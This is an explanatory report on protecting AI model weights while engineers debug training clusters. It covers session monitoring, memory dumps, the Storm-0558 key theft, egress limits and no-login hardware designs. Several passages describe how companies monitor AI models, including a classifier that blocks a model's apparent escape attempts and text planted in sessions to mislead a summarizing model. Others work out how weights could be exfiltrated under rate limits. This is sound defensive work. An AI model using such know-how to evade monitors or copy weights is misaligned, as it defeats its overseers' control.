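Automatic flags can cover every session, but false alarms quickly become a burden. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Google has used to look for insider threats since 2018. The paper points out that even a 0.1% false-positive rate would give a company with 10 million logged events a day 10,000 false alerts a day, and that analysts would soon ignore them.

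Facade compares what is known about an employee, such as their role, team and meetings, with the people who usually open a given document, database table or internal website. A large mismatch raises an alert. Kantchelian and colleagues tested Facade by mixing simulated attacks into Google's real activity. Its false-positive rate was as low as 0.0003% for single events and below 0.01% for detecting attackers. For 100,000 employees, the latter is roughly ten false alarms a day. Google accepts that such a strict threshold misses more attacks. In its first weeks, Facade found several real malicious events that nobody had suspected.

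If each of the 100 weekly sessions contains 200 commands, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce 200 false alerts a week, while Facade's best rate would produce about one every 17 weeks. But that rate comes from documents, tables and web requests, where Google has billions of ordinary events to learn from. A similar detector would probably do worse on debugging sessions, because they are rare and an engineer investigating an unfamiliar fault will do unusual things for good reasons.

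No published study seems to measure how often people or software find theft in recordings of privileged sessions. Even for insider threats in general, the evidence is weak. Kantchelian and colleagues criticise the widely used CERT test dataset because its simulated employees behave too predictably, which can make false-positive rates look too low. *Chimera* (2025), which uses AI agents to simulate insider attacks, attributes high false-positive rates to a lack of realistic data.

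A colleague who watches the session live can interrupt it. In the example, this takes at least 67 hours of staff time a week, some of it at night. The colleague who approved the request already knows the plan and can notice when the engineer departs from it. They may still be too slow to stop a script, which at 5 GB per second could copy a node's 51 GB in about ten seconds while the screen shows nothing unusual.

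AI models can summarize every recording for a human reviewer. Teleport says that early customers cut review time by more than 90%, which would reduce the 67 hours to under seven. This vendor figure measures only time saved, and doesn't show whether the summaries include the actions that matter. Someone could also print text during a session to mislead the model, as with diagnostic agents that read logs.

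The model that summarizes recordings may also run on another company's computers. According to Teleport's *Session Recording Summaries*, summaries are off by default, and customers who turn them on can choose services such as OpenAI or Amazon Bedrock. For recordings that may contain weights, the operator should run the summarizing model inside the secure zone.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI plan to monitor

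Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 for the company's plan to log all critical development work centrally and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people and AI models. Anthropic calls this goal "eyes on everything" and intends it to prevent theft and sabotage and make sure nobody has manipulated training.

The goal was still on the list on 19 October 2026, with the same date, but the roadmap's updates don't mention any progress on it. The roadmap doesn't say whether "critical" activities include debugging sessions, or whether the records will contain whole sessions or just events. Some of these omissions may be deliberate, because Anthropic withholds parts of the document to avoid helping attackers.

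In August 2026, OpenAI said only that it was "improving our ability to collect and monitor security logs", but it gave more detail about how it monitors its AI models. Detectors pass suspicious activity to more thorough automated investigators, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern. If a likely violation is critical, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

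OpenAI's rule for unresolved alerts would also be useful for human sessions, because reviewers can dismiss a correct warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automatic flags on training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, as false positives. As a result, flawed environments stayed in use for too long. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It also says that it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact, although it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time. These cases concern AI models rather than engineers, but they are rare public evidence that a company can collect records and flags and still miss problems.

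### Deterrence, investigation and prevention

A recording doesn't stop anyone from copying the weights, and reviewing it later can't get the copy back. To prevent a theft, the software has to block the copying before it finishes. In its evaluations, Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks an AI model's apparent attempt to escape before the action runs. A proxy could similarly hold an unfamiliar script until a second person has read it.

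Recordings probably deter employees who expect to keep their jobs and know that someone reviews the sessions. They do much less to deter a thief using a stolen account, since the recording will carry the owner's name, or a spy who plans to leave the country. None of the companies reports having measured this effect.

Recordings are easier to justify as a tool for investigation. If weights leak, the company can use the recordings to find out who was logged in to which node, narrow down what they could have taken and decide which machines to rebuild. A complete record can also clear an engineer who was logged in during the leak but didn't cause it. When several recordings show engineers typing the same harmless commands, the company can add those commands to the reviewed list, so that the next engineer who faces the same fault doesn't need to log in.

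## Memory dumps, logs and failed parts that leave the secure zone

Debugging usually produces files, and the people who can interpret them often work outside the secure zone, on another team or at the company that made the hardware. Some of these files only describe the error, but others contain model weights or a key to the store that holds them. Broken hardware can be just as sensitive, because a failed disk may go back to its manufacturer with part of a checkpoint still on it.

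### What debugging leaves behind

What a memory dump contains depends on which memory the software copies:

| File | What it holds | Weights | Keys and passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program dump | One process's share of host memory | Yes, if a checkpoint is passing through the process | Often, such as the credential for the checkpoint store |
| Kernel dump | The operating system's memory, or all of the server's | Yes, if it covers the whole server | Yes, including keys for encrypted disks |
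| Accelerator dump | The GPU's memory and the state of its threads | Yes, unless someone excludes them | Unlikely |
| Profile | Names and timings of functions | No, but it can reveal the model's design | No |
| Log | Whatever text the software printed | Only if someone printed them | Sometimes, by accident |
| Copied checkpoint | The weights and the training state | All of them | Unlikely |

Engineers may copy a checkpoint to find out why a model did badly in an evaluation, and then forget to delete the copy. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating every location that stores checkpoints as a high-privilege system, which should include any folder that still holds such a copy.

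### Accelerator dumps with the memory left out

Accelerator dumps are most useful for illegal memory accesses, in which a GPU program reads or writes an address outside its own memory. Because the CPU doesn't wait for the GPU, it is running a different line of code by the time the GPU reports the error. Kaichao You (2025) writes in *CUDA Core Dump*, a guide for users of the model-serving software vLLM, that the resulting Python stack traces are almost always wrong. Making the CPU wait for each operation helps in simple cases, but not when the CPU launches a prerecorded batch of GPU operations at once.

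If dumps are on, the GPU's driver saves the GPU's state at the moment of the error. In one of the guide's examples, a program treats a small array as if it were about a million times longer and fills it with ones. The ordinary error message appears later, at a harmless sum. The dump shows a fill operation running on 40,960 blocks of threads, far too many for the array, which leads to the faulty line. In a real vLLM bug, the error message pointed to the code that exchanges data between GPUs, while the dump pointed to a function that encodes word positions.

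The dump in the first example left out the contents of the GPU's memory. Kaichao You recommends this because a full dump of a large model can take up hundreds of gigabytes. For this common type of crash, the useful part of the dump therefore contains almost no weights.

NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API* lists the settings for GPU core dumps. Dumps are off by default, but once enabled, they include every memory region the driver can access. Separate options exclude the GPU's main memory, which holds the weights, and several smaller working areas. Another option only logs the details of the error and writes no dump file, which makes it the safest choice on a training node. No option leaves the registers out of a dump file. Registers hold the numbers each thread is working on, so even a dump that excludes memory can contain small fragments of the weights.

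According to NVIDIA's debugger manual, *CUDA-GDB*, a GPU dump also triggers a CPU dump by default. An engineer who excludes the GPU's memory may therefore still save host memory that contains a checkpoint. The vLLM developers found little useful information in these CPU dumps. NVIDIA has an option that keeps the CPU process from aborting, but in their experiments it sometimes let a program continue with corrupted data, which would be unacceptable in training. Turning off CPU dumps in the operating system is safer.

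Dump settings in the job's launch environment permanently override those in the program. The file name setting can contain a command that receives the whole dump as input. One line in a launch script could therefore pass a node's GPU memory to another program, so reviewers have to check the script as well as the training code.

An engineer can also request a dump while a GPU program is running. vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* does this for a GPU function stuck in an endless loop, again without saving the memory. A broken link between GPUs doesn't produce a dump, however, because no single thread caused the error. vLLM also advises against enabling dumps in production, because they slow the GPU, and suggests waiting until engineers can reliably reproduce the error. By then they can often move the test to a clean host.

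### The Storm-0558 case

The best-known case of a secret that may have escaped in a memory dump involves a signing key rather than a model. In that case, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments, and of 503 related personal accounts in May and June 2023. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department. Investigators link it to the Chinese government.

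The group had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign the tokens that prove a user has logged in. With the key, the group could forge tokens for other people's accounts. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's email service let the group use it to open accounts at companies and government agencies too.

On 6 September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* described how the hacking group Storm-0558 probably stole a Microsoft signing key. In April 2021, a system that signed consumer logins crashed and produced a memory dump. Software was supposed to remove secrets from dumps, but a race condition (a bug that depends on timing) left the key in, and Microsoft's systems didn't detect it. Staff then moved the dump from an isolated network to a debugging environment on the internet-connected corporate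 network, where a scan for credentials also missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft no longer had logs that could show the theft.

On 12 March 2024, Microsoft corrected its September post to say that it had not found any crash dump containing the key. The race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the isolated environment, not whether the key could be in it. The post had also called moving the dump consistent with standard practice, and Microsoft now explained that this meant only that its rules didn't prohibit the move at the time. Its leading hypothesis was still that the key had left because of operational errors and that the group had found it in a debugging environment.

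The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) is much more critical. The board, a US panel of government and industry members, found that Microsoft realised soon after publishing the September post that parts of it were wrong. Microsoft admitted this to the board in November but corrected the post only in March, after repeated questions. It had at first told the board that the errors were "not material". The company investigated 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key when Microsoft created it and that the attacker had a quantum computer. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, it still didn't know how or when the group got the key.

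The board also writes that Microsoft had come to think the crash-dump theory was no more likely than the others. This is hard to reconcile with the leading hypothesis in the correction, unless Microsoft thought the key might have reached the debugging environment in some other form.

The link to the engineer's account is uncertain too. The engineer joined Microsoft when it bought Affirmed Networks, and Microsoft believes Storm-0558 had already compromised the engineer's device. The group was in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021 and looked for information about login systems. This is the group's only other known intrusion into that network, but the board found no direct evidence connecting it to the 2023 attack.

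Storm-0558 had the key and used it, and Microsoft's correction shows that its rules once allowed crash dumps to leave an isolated network. The case doesn't prove that any dump contained the key or that the group stole one, so it is weak evidence of how often debugging files leak secrets. It is better evidence that a company needs lasting records of what leaves its secure systems, because without them Microsoft could neither confirm its theory nor rule it out.

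Microsoft now prohibits staff from removing such dumps from production. Replacing the key on time would have made it useless in 2023, however it was stolen. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but stopped replacing these keys by hand that year after an outage linked to the process.

### Egress limits and the size of a dump

An egress limit can help protect a large model's weights because they take much longer to send out than a signing key, which is a few kilobytes at most and can be sent almost instantly. Security systems can also block unusually heavy traffic. Anthropic had "preliminary" egress limits by May 2025 and described them as more experimental than its other new controls. It hopes eventually to make them so low that copying the weights without detection would be very difficult, even for a thief who had broken into many of its other systems. Setting the limits forced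 the company to find out what data was leaving its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

Anthropic doesn't publish its limit and says that it is still improving these controls. At 100 megabits per second, a figure chosen only for illustration, 12.5 MB can leave each second:

| What leaves | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A log | 5 MB | 0.4 seconds |
| Operation records from 16,384 GPUs, at 1 MB each | 16 GB | 22 minutes |
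| The weights on one Llama 3 node | 51 GB | 68 minutes |
| A full dump of eight 80 GB accelerators | 640 GB | 14 hours |
| All the weights of the largest Llama 3 model | 810 GB | 18 hours |

A full dump takes almost as long to transfer out of the zone as the whole model, so a speed limit that hinders theft also keeps the engineer from getting the dump out. The operator could raise the limit for one night, but a thief could also use the higher limit. It is more practical to analyse the dump inside the zone and send out only the result.

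The limit has to apply to the whole zone's total outbound traffic. If each node could send 100 megabits per second, 16 nodes holding one pipeline stage each could together send out the model in 68 minutes. Even with a shared limit, the 18 hours needed to send the model is enough only if someone notices in time. A thief who used 1% of the allowed rate would need 75 days but would be much harder to spot among ordinary traffic. The thief could also round each weight to four bits, which would lose some quality but cut the model to about 203 GB and the time at full speed to four and a half hours.

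A cap on the daily total helps against both methods. At 1 GB a day, getting the full weights out would take more than two years, and the rounded ones almost seven months. But the cap would also block the 16 GB of operation records, even though they contain no weights, so the program that compares the records has to run inside the zone as well.

### Analysing a dump inside the zone

The simplest safeguard is to turn off program, kernel and accelerator dumps on every node that holds weights. An engineer who needs a dump can request it the same way they would request a login, naming the process and the memory regions. A colleague can quickly approve a dump that leaves out memory and look more closely at a request for a full one.

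The node should encrypt a full dump with a public key whose private key never leaves an analysis server inside the zone. NVIDIA's driver can pass the dump straight to another program, such as a compression program in NVIDIA's example. An encryption program could work the same way, so that the unencrypted dump never reaches the disk. Encryption protects the weights if someone steals the file, but not from an administrator of the node, who can read the memory directly.

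Writing a full 640 GB dump at 5 GB per second takes about two minutes, during which the program may appear frozen. If the recovery software stops the process, it may abort the dump. The software has to detect that a dump is in progress, and it can restart the job on a spare node while the dump finishes.

NVIDIA's debugger can open a dump on a machine without a GPU, so the analysis server can be an ordinary computer. A program on the server extracts the error type, function, line of code and stack trace, but not the values of variables. The result is usually a few kilobytes. Kaichao You recommends compiling the software with line numbers, because otherwise the dump may identify only the function. As with Flight Recorder's files, the operator should open each dump in an isolated process, in case an attacker has crafted it to exploit a bug in the debugger.

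If the automatic result doesn't explain the fault, an engineer with approval can log in to the analysis server in a recorded session. This server needs as much protection as the nodes, because full dumps from different pipeline stages could together contain the whole model.

Before a file leaves the zone, software can scan it for secrets. Scanners work best on credentials with a recognisable format, such as an API key that always starts with the same letters. They are less reliable with binary keys, which look like random bytes, and with anything compressed or encrypted. A rule that catches long blocks of numbers, like the one for session recordings, may miss weights that malicious code has disguised as error codes or timings.

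In its correction, Microsoft says its investigation found limitations in credential scanning but doesn't describe them. Its earlier claim that a scan missed the signing key is not good evidence, because Microsoft never found the dump that was supposedly scanned.

Allowing only files that fit a strict template is more reliable. An error report might have one field for the function, which has to match a name in the company's code, and another for the line number. A file with anything else stays inside the secure zone. Free text in logs is harder to restrict, but logs are small compared with the weights. If malicious code filled 250 logs a month with weights, at 5 MB each, copying all 810 GB would take 54 years. The same code could still leak a key in the first log, so the operator should replace any credential that a released file might contain.

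Every dump should also have a deletion date, perhaps a week after the engineer closes the ticket, and software should enforce it. The record of who made, opened or moved the dump should last for years, like the command records of privileged sessions.

### What the vendor needs to see

The manufacturer can often start diagnosing a faulty accelerator from its serial number, driver version, XID error codes, memory error counts and diagnostic test results. These fit in a few megabytes of text and contain no weights. The operator should still check them for machine names, network addresses and details of the job.

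If the vendor's engineers need to see the fault happen, the operator can let them test a drained and wiped node outside the secure zone. For a software bug, the operator can instead send a short program that triggers it, as Anthropic did with the compiler bug.

A fault is difficult to handle if it disappears when the operator cuts the power to wipe the node. In that case, the operator's own staff can run the vendor's tests inside the zone and send back the results. This is slower than giving the vendor a login, but it keeps an outsider from accessing memory that holds weights. The vendor's test program also needs a review, since it may collect more data than is needed to diagnose the fault.

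### Parts that keep data without power

An egress limit on the network doesn't stop a technician from carrying out a disk. Some parts lose their contents when the power goes off, and others keep them for years:

| Part | Data without power | What it might hold | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator and host memory | Fades, usually within seconds or minutes | Weights | Leave it unpowered for a while, then return it |
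| Disks and solid-state drives | Stays | Checkpoints, dumps, logs | Erase working drives; destroy failed ones |
| Firmware chips on accelerators and network cards | Stays | Settings, error counts, possibly malicious code | Return or keep the part, depending on the threat |
| Baseboard management controller | Stays | Passwords, logs, network addresses | Reset it and replace its passwords, or destroy the board |

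Memory keeps its contents longer when it is cold, so the waiting time should include a wide safety margin.

Drives are the bigger problem because a drive that no longer responds can't erase itself, but a specialist may still be able to read it. If the operator encrypted the drive before it failed and stored the key elsewhere, deleting the key makes the data unreadable. An operator worried about state-backed attackers may still prefer to shred the drive in case someone copied the key earlier. Anthropic lists procedures for securely destroying media among its controls but doesn't describe them.

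Vendors often want a failed part back before they replace it under warranty. Some server makers sell contracts that let customers keep failed drives. An AI company may find it harder to get such terms for accelerators, because the small number of suppliers weakens buyers' bargaining power, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out.

Destroying failed accelerators is expensive. During the 54 days of the Llama 3 run, faulty GPUs and GPU memory caused 220 interruptions. If a quarter of these led to a replacement and each accelerator cost $30,000, destroying all 55 would cost about $1.65 million. That is 4% of the roughly $42 million the cluster would cost over the same period at $2 per accelerator-hour. The replacement rate and accelerator price are guesses, but the expense is hard for most operators to justify, because an accelerator's main memory loses the weights without power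 and its firmware chips are far too small to hold them.

A repaired part can also be a threat when it returns to the zone, because someone may have changed its firmware while it was away. The operator should treat it like a new part from outside, check or reinstall the firmware, and test it on a machine that holds no model weights before putting it back in a training node.

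## Clusters with no operator login and the debug modes of protected hardware

Approvals, time limits and recordings apply only where an engineer can log in to a node. An operator can instead build nodes that nobody can log in to, even its own administrators in an emergency. Apple and Amazon run large services this way, but their best-documented AI services run finished models rather than train new ones.

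### Apple's servers without a shell

When a request is too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, the device can send it to Apple's cloud service, Private Cloud Compute. *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the service, explains how Apple keeps users' data from its own staff. The design protects users' requests rather than model weights, but an AI company could use many of the same methods to protect weights.

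The post argues against break-glass access. Even a company that carefully controls who gets an emergency login will find it very hard to limit what that person does once logged in. An administrator backing up a failing server could accidentally copy users' data. Ransomware groups also try to steal administrators' credentials to use these logins themselves.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute nodes have no remote shell or debugging tools, and nobody can turn on the developer mode that other Apple devices have. Staff get a small, fixed set of operational metrics instead. The nodes also lack general-purpose logging, so a log can leave a node only if Apple has specified its structure in advance and audited it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* released the source code of the program that filters these logs and offers up to $250,000 for a way to get users' request data out of the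 protected system.

Each node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node, and nobody can add code while the node is running, so Apple has to release new software to fix a bug. Apple promises to publish every production release for inspection. Users' devices send data only to nodes with an attestation showing that they run a release on Apple's public list. An attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about which software and settings it is running. If Apple added a shell without listing the new release, users' devices would not send data to those nodes.

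A restart changes the key that encrypts the node's data storage, so nobody can read what the node wrote there earlier. This protects users, but it also prevents an engineer from restarting a crashed node to examine its files. The engineer has to work from the approved logs or reproduce the fault elsewhere. Apple offers outside researchers a simulated node that runs on a Mac and is much like a clean host.

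Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the service's 2026 extension to Google's data centres, where it runs on NVIDIA GPUs with the same ban on privileged access. So the approach doesn't depend on Apple's own chips. When Apple announced the extension, though, it was still phasing in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

### Amazon's hosts without a login

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, runs customers' software in virtual machines, which behave like separate computers but share a physical server, called the host. AWS has removed the login from hosts built with Amazon's Nitro System, and its staff cannot read the memory of customers' machines on them. For maintenance, staff use a limited set of commands that check the person's identity and permissions and record each use. None can return customers' data.

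*Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) gives the system's launch date as 2017. The hypervisor, the software that divides a host into virtual machines, has no shell and no interactive debugging. It waits for instructions and never initiates communication with other parts of the system. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, any attempt to do so would clearly indicate a bug or a break-in and would set off an alarm.

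AWS acknowledges that in rare cases its staff cannot debug a subtle fault on the production host. They then work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce the fault on separate Nitro debugging hardware. AWS says this is less convenient but a better tradeoff for customers, and that it therefore has to test its systems more thoroughly before release. It doesn't say how often these cases occur or how long they take, which an AI company would need to know before copying the design.

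NCC Group, a British security firm, conducted the outside review of Nitro that came up in the dispute over Anthropic's policy. AWS quotes the firm's finding of no gaps "as a matter of design", which is a judgement about the architecture and doesn't rule out mistakes in the code. Amazon has since added a component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that virtual machines are isolated from each other. The proof is stronger evidence than a design review, but it covers this component and not the software customers run.

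Nitro locks out Amazon's staff, but an AI company that trains on rented Nitro hosts can still let its own engineers log in to the virtual machines that hold the weights. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains how a customer can block this access too. It recommends removing all interactive access, allowing only trusted software, and making all storage read-only. Read-only storage suits a finished model, but a training job has to save checkpoints.

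Amazon applies the no-login design to its own AI services through Mantle, the software that runs models for its Bedrock service. AWS says that Mantle gives operators no technical means of reaching customers' data, and according to its *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, every model on Bedrock runs on Mantle. Like Private Cloud Compute, Bedrock's inference service answers requests with models that are already trained.

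### Why training is harder to close off

Restarting a node that serves a finished model loses little. Apple's nodes delete each request after answering it, so replacing a broken one loses only a few unfinished answers. But a training job carries its state forward for months, so an error in today's weights may have begun weeks ago on a machine that is no longer part of the job.

The code also changes more often. On ByteDance's training platform, engineers restarted jobs to change code or data roughly 9,500 times in three months, or 105 times a day. If each change needed a 30-minute review before someone signed it, the reviews would take 52 hours a day, enough work for six or seven people. That platform ran jobs of all sizes, and a single frontier run would need far fewer reviews. But thousands of accelerators may sit idle while an urgent fix waits for a signature.

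Apple's nodes can't compile code at runtime, which stops an attacker from creating new programs on them. Training software often compiles GPU programs after a job starts, when the shapes of the tensors are known. Under Apple's rule, an AI company would have to compile and sign a version for every shape in advance.

Apple checks its model files in the same way as its code, because a finished model doesn't change. But training changes the weights at every step, so no one can approve a hash of them beforehand. Attestation can show that a node started with the right training program, but not that its weights are correct. To check the weights, an engineer still needs the statistics and replays described earlier.

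### Debug modes in protected hardware

On an ordinary server, the host's administrator can read everything in a virtual machine's memory. Confidential computing uses hardware features to prevent this by encrypting the memory or blocking the host's access to it. Developers still need to debug their programs, so manufacturers include a mode that relaxes the protection.

AMD's version for server processors is called SEV-SNP. Each virtual machine starts with a policy that includes a setting to allow debugging. The host can have the processor decrypt the virtual machine's memory only if this setting is on, whatever rights the host's administrator has. Nobody can change the setting while the virtual machine is running, and the processor includes it in the attestation.

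NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have a protected mode and a developer mode called DevTools. In developer mode, programs go through the same steps as in protected mode, but the security protections are off and the performance counters are on. These counters are circuits that record, for example, how busy the computing units are and how much data moves to and from memory. Protected mode disables them because an observer could use the counts to learn something about the calculation.

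Without the counters, engineers lose the detailed profiler measurements, such as those from NVIDIA's Nsight Compute, that help explain why a GPU function is slow. The training program can still time its own functions, and the communication library can still number its collective operations. An engineer could see that one node takes 30% longer than the others, but might not know whether its GPUs are waiting for memory. To find out, the engineer can restart the node in the developer mode with random weights, which usually reproduce a slowdown well enough.

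### How a key service refuses a machine in debug mode

The operator can make sure that no machine in debug mode ever holds the real weights. It encrypts the weights in storage and keeps the decryption key in a separate key service. A node that wants the key has to prove what it is running:

1. The key service sends the node a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.
2. A program in the virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys and gives the processor a hash of the random number and the public key.
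3. The processor signs an attestation that contains this hash, a hash of the software that the virtual machine started with, the firmware version and the debug setting. Each GPU signs a separate attestation of its own firmware and settings.
4. The key service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates. It also checks that the software is on an approved list and that debugging is off on the processor and every GPU.
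5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, so that only the program from step 2 can read it. If debugging is on anywhere, the service sends nothing.

A node that fails the check can still start and run programs. It just can't decrypt the real weights, so engineers can use it with substitute weights:

| | Protected mode | Debug mode |
|---|---|---|
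| Processor's debug setting | Off | On |
| GPU performance counters | Off | On |
| What the host can read of the virtual machine's memory | Encrypted data | Everything |
| Response of the key service | Sends the key | Refuses |
| Weights the node can use | Real | Random or openly published |

Amazon's Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines for sensitive data. Wilson describes checking an enclave's attestation before releasing secrets to it, and linking this check to Amazon's key service. In debug mode, an enclave's attestation contains zeros instead of the hashes of its software, so the enclave can't get a key whose policy requires the correct hashes.

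This arrangement lets engineers test the failed chip without relying entirely on a manual wipe, since any checkpoints left on the machine's disks stay encrypted. But they can't switch a running virtual machine to debug mode. They have to shut it down and start another, which destroys the memory contents that might have explained the fault.

The debug setting also controls only what someone can read from outside the virtual machine. If the approved software includes a shell, an engineer inside can read the weights even with debugging off. The key service therefore has to check the software's hash as carefully as the debug setting, and people have to review the software before adding its hash to the approved list. Attestation shows only which software started, so an attacker could still exploit a bug in it after the node has received the key.

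Whoever controls the approved list can add software that includes a shell. In Apple's design, the user's device checks the attestation against a public list, so Apple can't quietly make an exception. An AI company that protects its own weights usually owns both the nodes and the key service. It can keep a record that nobody can edit and require people from two teams to approve each addition, but the company still makes the final decision.

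OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach the GPU, so that only an authorised company's GPUs could decrypt them. OpenAI called confidential computing for GPUs nascent and warned that the CPU versions had already had vulnerabilities. Apple's 2026 extension shows the technology has since become usable for serving models at scale. It is less clear how well the technology works for a training run on 16,384 GPUs, where every node has to trust thousands of others and encrypt what it sends them.

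### Weight enclaves in the SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* contains one of the most detailed public designs for a cluster that keeps people away from weights during training. A non-profit task force published version 0.1, a preliminary draft, in March 2026. The standard is meant to enable AI companies to resist the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at these companies falls short of that level.

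The standard puts every system that needs direct access to the weights, including training systems, into a weight enclave, an isolated network inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Only tested and signed code may run in the enclave, and the standard bans interactive coding environments there. Engineers can experiment more freely in the larger network, which would be a natural place for clean hosts.

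Hardware at the enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave, even if every other defence fails. Logs and traces from debugging would count towards this limit, along with all the enclave's other output. The standard suggests combining results inside the enclave before sending them out, but doesn't specify what the limit should be.

For privileged actions, the standard builds on NIST's dual authorization, with emphasis on commands that involve the weights or their encryption keys. At least one of the two people authorizing an operation on the weights must be a custodian from the highest vetting tier. The standard also repeats NIST's warning to consider the risk of dual authorization when safety requires an immediate response.

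The rules for in-person repairs are stricter still. Two authorised people must be present at all times, and someone from the highest tier must escort a vendor's technician throughout the visit. At the replacement rate assumed earlier for Llama 3's cluster, 55 accelerators in 54 days, staff would have to arrange such a visit about once a day. That seems manageable if the company has enough custodians on each shift.

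The standard goes beyond the debug settings of current hardware by requiring accelerators that can deny the host access to their memory without relying on the host's processor. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs don't meet this requirement, because their memory isolation depends on the host processor's protected environment. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their protections cover.

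Another unsolved problem is a composition attack, in which someone combines several approved operations to steal data. One diagnostic command might test a block of memory by copying it to a temporary file, and another might return the contents of temporary files. A reviewer looking at each command separately could reasonably approve both. The standard suggests having the accelerator's firmware enforce an approved sequence of operations, or allowing only larger, combined operations that someone has checked for leaks. It leaves open whether either would be practical for training.

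The draft covers ordinary maintenance in much less detail. NIST's catalogue has a family of controls for repairs and remote diagnosis, but the draft's ten families don't include it. The draft also doesn't specify whether a debugger counts as an interactive coding environment, or what engineers should do if the signing system fails during an outage. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare and leaves the rest to later versions, so these omissions don't imply permission. But a company can't yet use the standard to decide how to debug a hung job in an enclave.

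### Anthropic's mock research environment

Judging such a design properly requires knowing how much it slows research. *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of Anthropic's safety roadmap, describes a plan to measure this. In February 2026 the company listed a "mock secure research environment" among several possible projects. The environment would simulate isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and strict physical security on a very small scale, to find out how they affected productivity. Another possible project was a study of whether Anthropic could use confidential computing throughout a model's research and development. In April the company chose the mock environment but not the study.

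On 5 May, Anthropic postponed the first phase from mid-May to the end of September to work on more immediate security improvements. It also wrote that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. This scepticism came before the experiment, so it reflects staff expectations rather than measurements.

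On 19 October, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had broadly achieved the main parts of the project. Most of the effort went into prototype environments, where it ran workloads to test how much they reduced productivity. It also listed the controls it would need and began putting them into production, but did little on physical security.

The update doesn't give a figure for lost productivity, name the workloads Anthropic tested, or say whether engineers had to debug a failed training job. It also doesn't withdraw the doubts from May, although Anthropic now plans to deploy systems that serve models in isolated environments "in the near future". Anthropic announced no such plan for training.

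### Removing the login or guarding it

Apple's argument applies to training too, since neither approval nor review can reliably stop a script that copies the weights in seconds. If there is no login, nobody can steal or misuse it. Outsiders can also verify that there is no login more easily than they can verify that approvers read each request carefully, because they can inspect the published software and confirm by its hash that the nodes run it.

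In its 2024 post, OpenAI started from the opposite premise, that "infrastructure requires management and that management requires access". Amazon's experience partly supports both positions. It has run hosts without a login since 2017, but still encounters faults it can't debug in place. Amazon can reproduce those faults on other hardware, but a training fault may depend on trained weights that the company training the model won't allow on a debugging machine.

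How much this matters depends on how many faults need a person on a live node with the real weights, and published failure counts don't separate these from the rest. Suppose one such fault occurs each month and takes two extra days to find without a login. If the whole job has to stop, a company running 16,384 accelerators at $2 an hour each loses about $1.6 million, or a fifteenth of the cluster's monthly cost. If the job can continue on older code, the company loses mainly the engineers' time. A company that thinks its weights are worth billions of dollars might accept even the larger loss, but repeated delays could set back a whole model.

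Apple and Amazon provide good evidence that an operator doesn't need a login on clusters that only serve finished models. On a training cluster, a company could remove the login from ordinary nodes and build a second version of the node software with a shell and a debugger. The key service would release the key to the weights to that version only on one named node, after two people had approved. In a cluster like Llama 3's, the other 2,047 nodes would have no login for a thief to use.

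The node has to restart to load the second version, so the ordinary software needs a reviewed program that saves the stuck process's memory to an encrypted file inside the secure zone before the restart. Engineers could then examine the file, though they couldn't watch the fault as it happened. They could still read the weights on that node during the session, so the company would need the same recording and egress limits as for any other privileged login.
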